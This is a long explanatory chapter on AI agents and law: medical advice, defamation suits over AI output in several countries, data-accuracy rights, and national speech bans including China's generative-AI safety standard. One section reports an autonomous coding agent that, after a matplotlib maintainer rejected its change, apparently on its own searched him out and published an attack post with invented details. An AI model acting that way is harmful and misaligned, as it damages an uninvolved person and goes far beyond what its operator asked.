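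A model that diagnoses written cases well may still give poor advice to a patient at home. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and let some of them consult a chatbot. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but the people using them did so in under 35%, no better than a control group. Users left out important details or misread the replies. The models dated from 2024 and are well behind current ones, but even a stronger model must ask the right questions to learn about symptoms that users don't mention.

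An agent can also help patients by assisting their clinicians. Korom and colleagues (2025), who included OpenAI staff, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Reviewing doctors found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. Assisting clinicians raises fewer legal problems than advising patients directly, because a clinician makes the decision.

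Telling someone to consult a doctor does not help if she cannot reach a clinic. The agent should give her as much of the answer as the law allows, which is usually much more than a referral. With a medicine like Wan's, it can explain that stopping suddenly may cause seizures, help her find a pharmacist or nurse she can phone, and keep helping until she has reached one. It should still not design a schedule for reducing the dose, because a wrong schedule is most dangerous where nobody nearby can treat a seizure.

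## Claims that damage a person's reputation

In the insurance example, the customer's last request is for the agent to post online that her doctor was drunk. If he was sober, he could probably sue in all four cities. Even if he was drunk, she may have to prove it in Nairobi and Berlin, and in Seoul she could commit a crime by saying so.

### Defamation and its neighbours

In most countries, as in New York, defamation is at its core a statement that harms someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. The person suing must also show that readers can tell who the statement is about. Countries differ on whether that person must also show that the statement was false, that the speaker was at fault, or that the statement caused a loss.

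Other laws cover statements that look similar:

| What happens | What it usually is |
|---|---|
| The agent posts "my doctor was drunk", and he was sober | Defamation |
| The agent posts "my doctor is a pompous fool" | At most an insult, which is a crime in Germany, Japan and South Korea but normally lawful in the United States |
| The agent posts that the doctor is in treatment for alcoholism, and he is | Invasion of privacy |
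| The agent notes in the insurer's files that the doctor drinks, he doesn't, and nobody outside reads the note | Inaccurate personal data |

One post can belong in several rows. A true post about the doctor's treatment could also count as defamation in countries where truth is not a full defence.

### Five questions in nine countries

The table gives the general position. "Host" means a company that stores what its users post, such as a review site.

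| Country | Is truth a full defence? | Who must prove it? | Fault needed in a civil claim | Is defamation a crime? | Is a host shielded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, with rare exceptions | Usually the claimant | "Actual malice" for public figures, usually negligence for others | In some states, not California | Yes, very broadly |
| Germany | Usually | The speaker, if the claim is damaging | None for an order to stop; intent or negligence for damages | Yes | Until it learns of the violation |
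| South Korea | No, the statement must also serve the public interest | The speaker | Intent or negligence | Yes, even if true | Partly, if it blocks posts on request |
| Japan | No, the statement must also serve the public interest | The speaker | Intent or negligence | Yes, even if true | Until it knows or should know |
| China | Usually, though privacy law may still apply | Varies in practice | Intent or negligence | In serious cases, if the speaker invented the facts | Until it knows or should know |
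| India | In civil cases | The speaker | Traditionally none | Yes, unless true and for the public good | Until a court or the government notifies it |
| Kenya | Yes | The speaker | Traditionally none | The general offence ended in 2017 | No broad shield in statute |
| Nigeria | In civil cases | The speaker | Traditionally none | Yes, unless true and for the public benefit | No broad shield in statute |
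| South Africa | No, the statement must also be for the public benefit | The speaker | Intent, which courts presume | Not since 2024 | Yes, if it belongs to a recognised industry body |

Defamation claims are hardest to win in the United States. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned a $500,000 award to an Alabama official over minor errors in a civil rights advertisement. It held that public officials must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Court later extended this rule to public figures.

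German law puts the burden of proof on the speaker when a factual claim could seriously harm someone's reputation. If she cannot prove the claim, the court treats it as untrue. Spreading such a claim is also a crime, with a higher penalty if she knew it was false.

In South Korea, damaging someone's reputation can be a crime even if the statement is true. The Criminal Act allows up to two years in prison for true statements and up to five for false ones. For online statements intended to disparage, the limits rise to three and seven years. A speaker escapes punishment if the statement was true and made solely for the public interest, though courts require only that this be the main purpose.

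South Korea's Constitutional Court voted five to four in 2021 to uphold the offence of damaging someone's reputation with true statements. In November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung told his justice ministry to consider abolishing it. A month later parliament targeted false statements instead, passing an amendment that lets courts order some publishers who knowingly spread false information online to pay up to five times the loss they caused. Anyone who posts in South Korea should check whether true statements can still be punished as defamation.

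Japan's Penal Code also covers damaging factual claims whether or not they are true, but it exempts true statements on matters of public interest. Japanese courts excuse a speaker whose claim was false but who had solid grounds for believing it. An agent that repeated a rumour would have trouble showing such grounds.

China's Civil Code protects news reports and criticism in the public interest unless the publisher invents or distorts facts, uses insulting language, or fails to make reasonable checks on seriously false material from others. The last condition matters for an agent that summarises web pages, because accurately repeating a false claim is no excuse if a reasonable check would have exposed it.

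Kenya's High Court struck down the general offence of criminal defamation in *Jacqueline Okuta v Attorney General* (2017). It found prison a disproportionate penalty when the injured person can sue for damages. But a 2018 cybercrime law made it an offence to publish false information likely to discredit someone's reputation, so the 2017 ruling alone understates the legal risk. Bloggers have challenged that offence in court.

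Most laws that protect online hosts from liability cover only content that other people wrote. Under Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides, but a company that helped create the information is not protected. An AI system composes its own sentences, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that Section 230 may not cover such output, though the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

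### American suits over invented accusations

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought one of the first AI defamation cases to reach a judgment. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and ChatGPT invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

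A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, on three independent grounds. Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes its reasoning:

1. **Meaning.** Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up and had seen repeated warnings. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact.
2. **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's place would have done. He argued that releasing a product known to make mistakes was itself negligent, but the court said this would amount to liability without fault. As a public figure he also needed actual malice, and he left unanswered an expert's testimony that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors.
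3. **Loss.** Walters conceded that he had suffered none.

The judgment is a limited precedent for AI companies because the only person who read the accusation against Walters didn't believe it. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, by contrast, says that it lost customers. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a suit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued the company.

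In a letter served on Google with the complaint, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, attributes the attempted move to the common belief that large companies do better before federal judges. The ruling did not address the merits. If Wolf River can prove its account, though, it has readers who believed the output and a loss, both of which Walters lacked.

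*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) also survived a motion to dismiss in July, before Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware Superior Court. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, called him a child rapist and linked him to a white supremacist. He alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and he bases this on the chatbot's own answers. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge called the theory sensational but would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the system could review its own programming.

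*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) treats a chatbot's account of how its maker trained it as a new way to prove actual malice. This evidence looks weak, because Starbuck's case depends on Bard having invented crimes, and a chatbot that does that can also invent an account of its training. Google's internal records would be far better evidence, and the ruling gives Starbuck a chance to ask for them.

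James Keene's suit against Google concerns what a company does after someone complains. Keene is an author whose work as an FBI informant in prison became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed. Keene alleges in his amended complaint, filed in October, that false claims continued until at least late September, long after he told Google about them. A company that knows of a specific false claim can no longer argue, as OpenAI did, that it took general care to avoid mistakes.

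### Two German orders

German courts have moved faster, partly because the claimants there sought injunctions rather than damages. An injunction doesn't require proof of fault or loss, so two of the three grounds on which Walters lost to OpenAI would not have defeated a claim for one.

Campact, a German campaigning association, obtained a court order against xAI in September 2025. A user of X had been discussing state funding with xAI's chatbot, Grok, whose account replied that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal budget. The Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) put the burden of proof on xAI because the claim was damaging in its context. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing. The court held that xAI had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them on the account. The order is a temporary injunction, a fast remedy that comes before any full trial.

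A second order, from May 2026, contains much fuller reasoning. When someone typed a Munich publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then answered "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies and cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

Google argued that it had only displayed what other websites said. LG München I (2026) rejected this argument because the overview had its own wording and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have compared the overview with those pages. The judges added that if Google were not responsible, the publisher might have nobody to sue, since the other websites had never made the accusation.

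The publisher had complained on February 2. Google replied that the e-mail address could not handle complaints and pointed to an online form. On February 24 it asked for more information. The court considered whether a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but did not need to decide this because the publisher had complained.

The court did allow Google to keep repeating the overview's claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector. The claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publisher had not shown that it was false.

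The court accepted that Google can in principle invoke freedom of opinion, but gave that freedom little weight because the opinion came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction, and because it rested on false facts. Security Management therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied AI statements free speech protection. Google has said that it will appeal.

### "Everyone knows that AI makes mistakes"

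AI companies could argue that their systems' output can never defame anyone. The argument is that a statement defames someone only if a reasonable reader takes it as fact, and that no reasonable reader takes AI output as fact, because readers know that AI systems make mistakes and the products carry warnings.

The Georgia court accepted a similar argument, but the reader in that case had seen the system fail before and had specific reasons to doubt it. If Wolf River's complaint is right, its former customers believed what the AI system said and cancelled their contracts. Belief depends on the reader, so a warning on the screen isn't enough to show that people didn't believe an AI system.

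Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true". The comparison is fair up to a point, because gossip with a disclaimer still spreads, and defamation law has never excused it on the basis of the disclaimer alone. But a gossip usually picks the story, whereas OpenAI did not know that the sentence about Walters existed. This difference is more relevant to whether OpenAI was at fault than to what the sentence meant.

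Both German courts rejected the defence. The Hamburg court held it against xAI that Grok had described its statements as based on facts, because this gave users a reason to trust them. In Munich, Google's lawyers said that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse it, just as a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it. They added that the overviews would be of little use if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link.

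The defence will also weaken with time. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects that as people come to trust AI more, courts will find it harder to assume that users don't take its output as fact. As AI becomes more accurate, its remaining errors also become more believable. Tedone thinks a claim like Walters's would still struggle under English law, which requires serious harm to reputation, because the only person who read the statement didn't believe it.

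The defence offers almost no protection for agents. ChatGPT's users see its warning, but the people who read an agent's email to a hotel or its public post have seen no warning and may not know that software wrote the text. An agent that posts under the customer's name also gives its claims the credibility of a patient who was in the room.

### Accuracy as a right

EU data protection law offers a remedy that avoids most of these arguments. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and people can demand correction or deletion without showing that anyone else read the data or thought less of them.

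In March 2025 the campaign group noyb used this rule on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill a third, according to Fortune (2025). Holmen would have had a weak defamation claim in many countries, because he was the only known reader. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) to Norway's data protection authority relies on the accuracy rule instead.

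Correcting a language model is harder than correcting a file. noyb's *AI hallucinations* acknowledges that ChatGPT stopped telling the murder story once it began searching the web for people's names, but says that the false data may still be inside the model. On this view, only retraining would remove it for certain. OpenAI could answer that the model doesn't store a sentence about Holmen and only tends to produce one. If the regulator upholds the complaint, it will have to decide whether stopping the output is enough.

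The GDPR covers only natural persons, so the Munich publisher could not use it. South Africa's POPIA also protects companies and lets them demand correction of false information. Kenya, South Korea and California give individuals similar rights, though each has exceptions.

Data protection law can also apply to hosts that would not be liable under defamation law. A user of a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held in C-492/23 that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, even though a user had written it.

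Before it publishes advertisements, a marketplace in that position must look for any that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) explains that the EU's usual protection from liability for hosts does not excuse a breach of these duties.

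*Image rights and false claims* (Woods, 2025) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends beyond marketplaces. If it covers review sites, a post about a doctor's alcoholism would need a check before it appeared, because it contains health data. It is less clear whether a post saying only that the doctor was drunk one afternoon would need one. The ruling also creates a practical problem for agents that post for other people, because the site would have to verify the person behind the agent.

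### An agent that published an attack

The AI systems in the cases above made their false claims in reply to users' questions or searches. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on someone, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had asked it to.

The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had offered a change to matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the maintainers want a human involved who understands any new code. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity, argued that he was a hypocrite and presented invented details as true.

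The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments, the operator usually replied with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said that no human ordered the attack or read it before publication. The file that set the agent's personality contained instructions to have strong opinions, not back down and champion free speech, but no instruction to harm anyone. It also contained none of the usual tricks for disabling a model's safeguards.

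Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while posing as an AI. His estimate seems reasonable, since the agent worked almost without pause for 59 hours and wrote long posts faster than a person could. But it is still one man's judgment, nobody has verified the operator's story, and the only activity logs are the public ones.

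Much of the post would probably count as opinion in the United States. "It's insecurity, plain and simple" is a guess at a motive, and readers could see the exchange for themselves. The invented details carry more legal risk because a court can check whether they are true. If the court treated Shambaugh as a public figure in this dispute, he would need to show actual malice, and an operator who never read the post did not know that it was false. Shambaugh could still argue that it was reckless to give an agent a public blog and tell it to handle critics on its own. If he counted as a private person, showing negligence would probably be enough, and that would be much easier here.

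The operator would struggle to claim Section 230's protection, since the words came from its own agent, not another user. A German court would not need to find the operator at fault to order it to stop publishing the claim. The court could follow the Hamburg reasoning and treat the operator as responsible for what appeared on the agent's blog.

All this assumes that Shambaugh could find someone to sue. The operator was anonymous and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent apologised within days but left the post online, and the operator kept it running for six days after the attack. Identifying the person behind an agent may be a bigger obstacle for its targets than any rule of defamation law.

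### The drunk doctor in four cities

Suppose the customer saw her doctor slur his words during an appointment. In one version he was drunk, and in the other he was sober but had low blood sugar. In both, she sincerely believes he was drunk. The table adds a middle case, in which he was drunk but she cannot prove it. It is based on the assumption that South Korea's offence of defamation by true statements is still in force.

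| City | Drunk, and she can prove it | Drunk, but she has no proof | Sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | Lawful | Her defence of truth fails | He can sue, even though she believed it |
| Berlin | Usually lawful | A court would probably order her to stop | A court would probably order her to stop, and may award damages if she was careless |
| Seoul | Lawful if mainly in the public interest, otherwise possibly a crime | Her defence is in doubt | He can sue if she was careless, and prosecution is possible |
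| Los Angeles | Lawful | Probably lawful, because he must prove that it is false | He can sue if she was at least negligent |

In Los Angeles, a false post would be especially serious because it attacks the doctor in his profession, so he normally wouldn't have to prove a specific financial loss. In Seoul, the customer's purpose could decide the case. In 2012 South Korea's Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had posted critical reviews of a postnatal care centre, reasoning that she had mainly wanted to inform other mothers. The customer has a similar defence if she posts to warn patients about a drunk doctor, but not if she posts to punish him over a bill.

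The insurer's own liability depends on how much of the post its agent writes. If the customer dictates the sentence and the agent posts it unchanged, the insurer can argue in Los Angeles that the information came from her and that Section 230 protects it. If the agent expands her complaint into three paragraphs and adds that the doctor "smelled of whisky", it has created a new factual claim. The Munich judgment supports this distinction, because Google lost over claims that its overview made and its sources did not.

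The review site is legally safer than either. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a lawyer could not force Yelp to take down reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. A site in Berlin would have to act once the doctor notified it of a clear violation, and one in Seoul could block the post for up to 30 days at his request.

The agent cannot tell which column of the table applies, because the file doesn't show whether the doctor was drunk. It can ask the customer what she saw and offer to post only that: "He slurred his words and could not finish his sentences." This is still damaging, but she can testify to it, and it remains true even if the cause was low blood sugar. If she wants to protect other patients, a confidential complaint to the body that licenses doctors carries much less legal risk in all four cities, and that body can find out whether he had been drinking.

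## Political, religious and moral content, and whether to follow local bans

The doctor in the insurance example could object to the customer's post because it is about him. Many countries also forbid statements that don't name any private person, such as a joke about a prophet or an insult to the crown. An agent that writes, translates and posts text for people around the world will encounter these bans.

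A provider has to work out what each ban on political, religious or moral content covers, and then decide whether its agent should follow it. The second step is needed because many people think that nobody should have to obey a blasphemy law, for example. Libel law mostly doesn't raise this problem, since few people think a provider should help its users libel doctors.

### What the bans protect

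Some bans protect people. Defamation law protects a person's reputation, and laws against fake sexual images protect the person shown. Violations of these laws have an identifiable victim, and the objection to publishing usually disappears if that person agreed to it. Laws against inciting violence also protect people, though the victims may be a whole group.

Other bans protect a state, a faith, public morals or an account of history:

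| What the ban protects | Law | What it forbids | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Thailand: Criminal Code, section 112 | Defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent | 15 years in prison for each offence |
| A faith | Kano State, Nigeria: Sharia Penal Code, section 382(b) | Publicly insulting the Quran or a prophet | Death |
| Public morals | Uganda: Anti-Homosexuality Act 2023, section 11 | "Promoting" homosexuality, including online | 20 years in prison |
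| A historical record | Germany: Criminal Code, section 130(3) | Publicly approving, denying or playing down Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the peace | 5 years in prison |

Thailand's minimum sentence for insulting the monarchy is three years, and courts can add up the terms for separate statements. In January 2024 an appeal court sentenced Mongkol Thirakot to 50 years over posts on Facebook. It is no defence to have only repeated someone else's words. In 2011 a court jailed the Thai-born American Joe Gordon for posting a translation of parts of a banned biography of the king. An agent that translated a foreign article about the monarchy and posted it for a user in Bangkok could expose her to the same charge.

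Kano is one of several northern Nigerian states that apply Islamic criminal law to Muslims. Nigeria's Criminal Code, which applies in the south, sets a maximum of two years in prison for insulting a religion. An agent that has only the user's country can't determine which penalty the user faces. It would also need the user's state and perhaps their religion, which is itself sensitive data under Nigerian law.

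Under Uganda's Act, promotion includes funding activities that "normalise" homosexuality and knowingly publishing material that encourages it. A company that breaks the ban on promotion can be fined up to a billion shillings (roughly $270,000) or lose its licence.

Germany exempts teaching, research, art and reporting on history from its ban on Holocaust denial, so an agent there can explain to a student what deniers claim and why they are wrong. The ban protects people as well as the historical record. In 1994 Germany's Constitutional Court treated denial as an insult to Jews living in Germany, because it denies the persecution that shaped their lives.

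In the United States, the First Amendment rules out nearly all such bans. The Supreme Court held in *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952) that New York could not ban a film for being "sacrilegious", and in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) that Texas could not punish a man for burning the flag. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if he means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Holocaust denial is legal. Obscenity is the main kind of content that the government can still ban to protect public morals. But the First Amendment restricts only the government, so an American provider may still have its agent refuse to produce any of this content.

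### China's 31 risks

China has written its bans into detailed rules for AI. In February 2024 a committee that drafts cybersecurity standards listed 31 safety risks that generative AI services must test for, in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). They fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the country's image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
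| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorised use of someone's likeness |
| Failures in services with high safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in a medical service |

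Most of the list would look familiar to a European or American regulator. The first group is the exception, because it combines threats to people, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred, with threats to the Communist Party's political order. The group ends with a catch-all for anything else Chinese law prohibits.

A provider needs at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the other risks. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update weekly.

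A model passes only if at least 90% of a sample of its answers contain none of the 31 risks. TC260 also limits how far a provider can rely on refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A provider therefore can't pass by having its model decline to discuss politics, because the model has to answer many political questions and stay within the official limits.

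The national standard that followed, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025 and keeps the 31 risks almost unchanged. It labels the list "for reference", whereas the 2024 document called it normative. The difference is smaller than it sounds because the main text still requires 90% of sampled output to be free of those risks. The standard also tells providers to answer every question except those that are obviously extreme or obviously attempt to obtain illegal content.

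The standard is recommended, so it does not bind providers as a statute does. But it supports the registration process for AI services that can shape public opinion, so a company that ignores it may struggle to register. Its translators at Georgetown University find it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies are competing so hard.

### The restrictions on Grok

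Four governments have restricted xAI's chatbot Grok, though not all for the same reasons. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts on X. The authorities had accused it of insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) identifies the court as Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace.

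Turkey's order to block some Grok content was based on about 50 posts. A minister said that Turkey had not banned Grok completely but would if necessary, according to Newswav's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdoğan, religious values*.

The order may have had little effect. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* reports that nobody implemented it, and that a court later ordered a block on Grok's whole X account under a law on national security and public order. At the time of that report, X had not complied and users in Turkey could still see the account, but bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* describes it as blocked. The second order did not cover the version of Grok built into X, so people could still ask it the same questions in private.

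Indonesia blocked all of Grok on January 10, 2026, after people had used it to undress women and children in photographs. The communications minister said she wanted to protect "women, children and the larger community" from fake pornography (Fortune, 2026). *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* reports that the government also called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Nangoy, 2026).

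Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI and found their answers insufficient. The Philippines also blocked Grok for a time, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

These blocks were short. Euronews' *Indonesia allows Grok back online as Elon Musk vows for service improvements* (2026) reports that Malaysia lifted its restriction after the company took preventive measures. Indonesia restored access on February 1 "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X had promised in writing to improve the service and prevent abuse.

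The Turkish order protected the president, the country's late founder and a religion. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks mainly protected the people in the pictures, though both countries also have strict laws on pornography. Malaysia's regulator combined protecting people with restricting pornography, listing "obscene" and "indecent" images alongside "non-consensual" ones. A provider that wanted only to protect people would stop its agent from creating images that undress real people. To meet both aims, it would also have to stop the agent from creating nudes of invented people, even though these harm no identifiable person.

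### The argument for obeying

Two groups of scholars have argued that AI systems should follow the law. Applied to bans on speech, their reasoning runs like this:

1. Law made through a legitimate process has more authority than values chosen by a company.
2. People can contest a law in court and amend it, whereas they have little say in a company's rules.
3. Users, governments and companies expect AI systems to obey the law.
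4. So an agent should follow the bans of the country where it operates, even if its provider dislikes them.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop the first premise using a 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini. It drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused Google of imposing its staff's politics on everyone. AI developers are unelected and make up only a narrow slice of humanity. Law, unlike ethics, also has recognised sources, such as constitutions and statutes, and courts that can settle disputes about its meaning.

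The complaint about developers is stronger outside the United States, because a voter in Kampala can't even ask Congress to regulate Google, as a voter in Ohio can.

Most of the second and third premises come from Kolt, Caputo and colleagues' *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). They point out that real disputes test legal rules, and that an AI system designed to follow the law would also follow later amendments. Users and developers may also want such a system because it lowers their risk of being sued.

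Neither group argues for the fourth step in this form. O'Keefe and colleagues make their claim about law in "a republic" and care most about agents that work for governments. They leave open which laws an agent should follow and how strictly. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim about legitimacy to democracies under the rule of law and treat legal compliance as a minimum standard. But a provider that tells its agent to "follow applicable law" in every country has in practice accepted the fourth step, so it matters whether the premises support it.

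### Laws made without consent

The first premise, that local bans have a democratic mandate, doesn't hold everywhere. Thailand's present penalties for insulting the king date from 1976, when a military junta raised them by decree after a coup. China's 31 risks come from a technical committee in a country without competitive national elections. A company's values have no democratic mandate either, so the provider has no reason on this ground to prefer the junta's decree to its own values.

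Democratic support for a ban does not settle whether an AI agent should follow it. Almost every Ugandan legislator who voted on the Anti-Homosexuality Act supported it, and the Act was popular. But it restricts what a small minority and its allies may say, and they had no realistic chance of outvoting it. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar worry about taxes that fall on a minority too weak politically to challenge them. They also say that an AI system should clearly refuse to follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but acknowledge that many other cases are harder.

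The premise holds for some bans that an American provider might dislike. German voters could elect a parliament that would repeal the law on Holocaust denial, but they have not. South Korea is also a democracy, and its National Security Act allows up to seven years in prison for praising North Korea in a way that endangers the state. The Constitutional Court upheld that ban in 2023. Someone who thinks the Korean law is mistaken can still accept that Koreans have a better claim to decide the question than a company in San Francisco does.

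### Bans that protect themselves

Bans on political speech can also make the second premise false, because they may restrict the debate needed to change them. In 2023 the Move Forward party won the most seats in Thailand's general election after promising to amend section 112. The Constitutional Court ruled that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order, and in August 2024 it dissolved the party.

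In Germany, by contrast, anyone may argue that parliament should repeal the ban on Holocaust denial, provided they don't deny the Holocaust while doing so. Uganda lies somewhere in between. Opponents of its Anti-Homosexuality Act challenged it in the Constitutional Court, which in April 2024 struck down some sections but left most of the ban on promotion in force. It is uncertain whether someone could campaign for repeal without "promoting" homosexuality.

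This suggests that a provider could check, for any ban, whether people in the country can openly argue for its repeal. If they can, the claim that the law reflects local judgement is much more believable. If they can't, an agent that obeys the ban helps to keep people from challenging it.

Agents could also enforce bans more strictly than states ever have. Police can't read every conversation, and states rarely prosecute every breach. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a concern that automated compliance could give rarely enforced rules more force than legislators intended. An agent that declined every request to discuss the Thai king critically would apply section 112 to millions of drafts and private questions that no prosecutor would have seen.

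### The human rights test

One way to sort the bans is to ask whether they comply with international human rights law, which Kolt and colleagues suggest as a possible corrective to unjust domestic law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression and sets three conditions for restricting it:

1. **Law.** A law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
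2. **Aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. **Necessity.** It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

The aims are broad enough to cover most of the bans in this section, so the third condition usually decides whether a ban is allowed. In its 2011 interpretation of the article, the Human Rights Committee (the UN experts who monitor the covenant) expressed concern about lèse-majesté laws and said that penalties should not be harsher merely because of who was insulted. Section 112 clearly falls short of this standard.

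In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights similarly held that Turkey had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him under its special law against insulting the president.

The committee also considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the covenant unless they target incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In April 2025 the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled against two of Kano's blasphemy provisions. It found that one was too vague, which fails the first condition, and that the death penalty in section 382(b) was disproportionate, which fails the third. Kano's government said it would keep the law.

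Courts don't have to treat public morals as whatever the majority believes. A Russian court fined a woman for displaying posters near a school, including one that read "Homosexuality is normal". In *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), the UN committee found a violation because Russia had not shown why it needed to restrict speech about homosexuality in particular. Uganda's ban is broader and its penalties are far heavier, so it would probably be a violation too.

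Germany's ban is the most likely of the four to pass. The committee rejects laws that punish people merely for opinions about historical facts, but in *Faurisson v. France* (1996) it accepted the conviction of a Holocaust denier because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. On that reasoning, the German law is justified to the extent that it protects people, rather than the truth about history.

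The test can give uncomfortable results. Indonesia had a better reason than Turkey for its restrictions, but it blocked every use of Grok, including harmless ones, whereas Turkey's first order covered about 50 posts. The UN committee says restrictions on websites should target specific content and not shut down whole services. Indonesia's best reply is that the block was temporary and that the company could not yet separate the harmful function from the rest.

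A provider that applies Article 19 also has to act as a judge, which it has no mandate to do. It can reduce this problem by relying on existing rulings. Uganda, Thailand and Nigeria all joined the covenant voluntarily, and Nigeria accepted the ECOWAS court's jurisdiction, so following such rulings is quite different from applying the provider's own idea of free speech. The method is weaker in China, which signed the covenant but never ratified it, and in Malaysia, which has not joined.

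### What users expect, and what could hurt them

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from companies. Kolt and colleagues cite developers' specifications, which require legal compliance, and developers' wish to avoid liability. They add the condition that the laws come from legitimate institutions. None of this shows what a Thai student expects when she asks an agent in private why the king's critics are in prison.

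Different users probably expect different things. The insurer has offices, staff and a licence to protect in each city, so it wants an agent that stays within local law. The student may want an honest answer, but she would be furious if the agent posted her opinion publicly without warning her about section 112.

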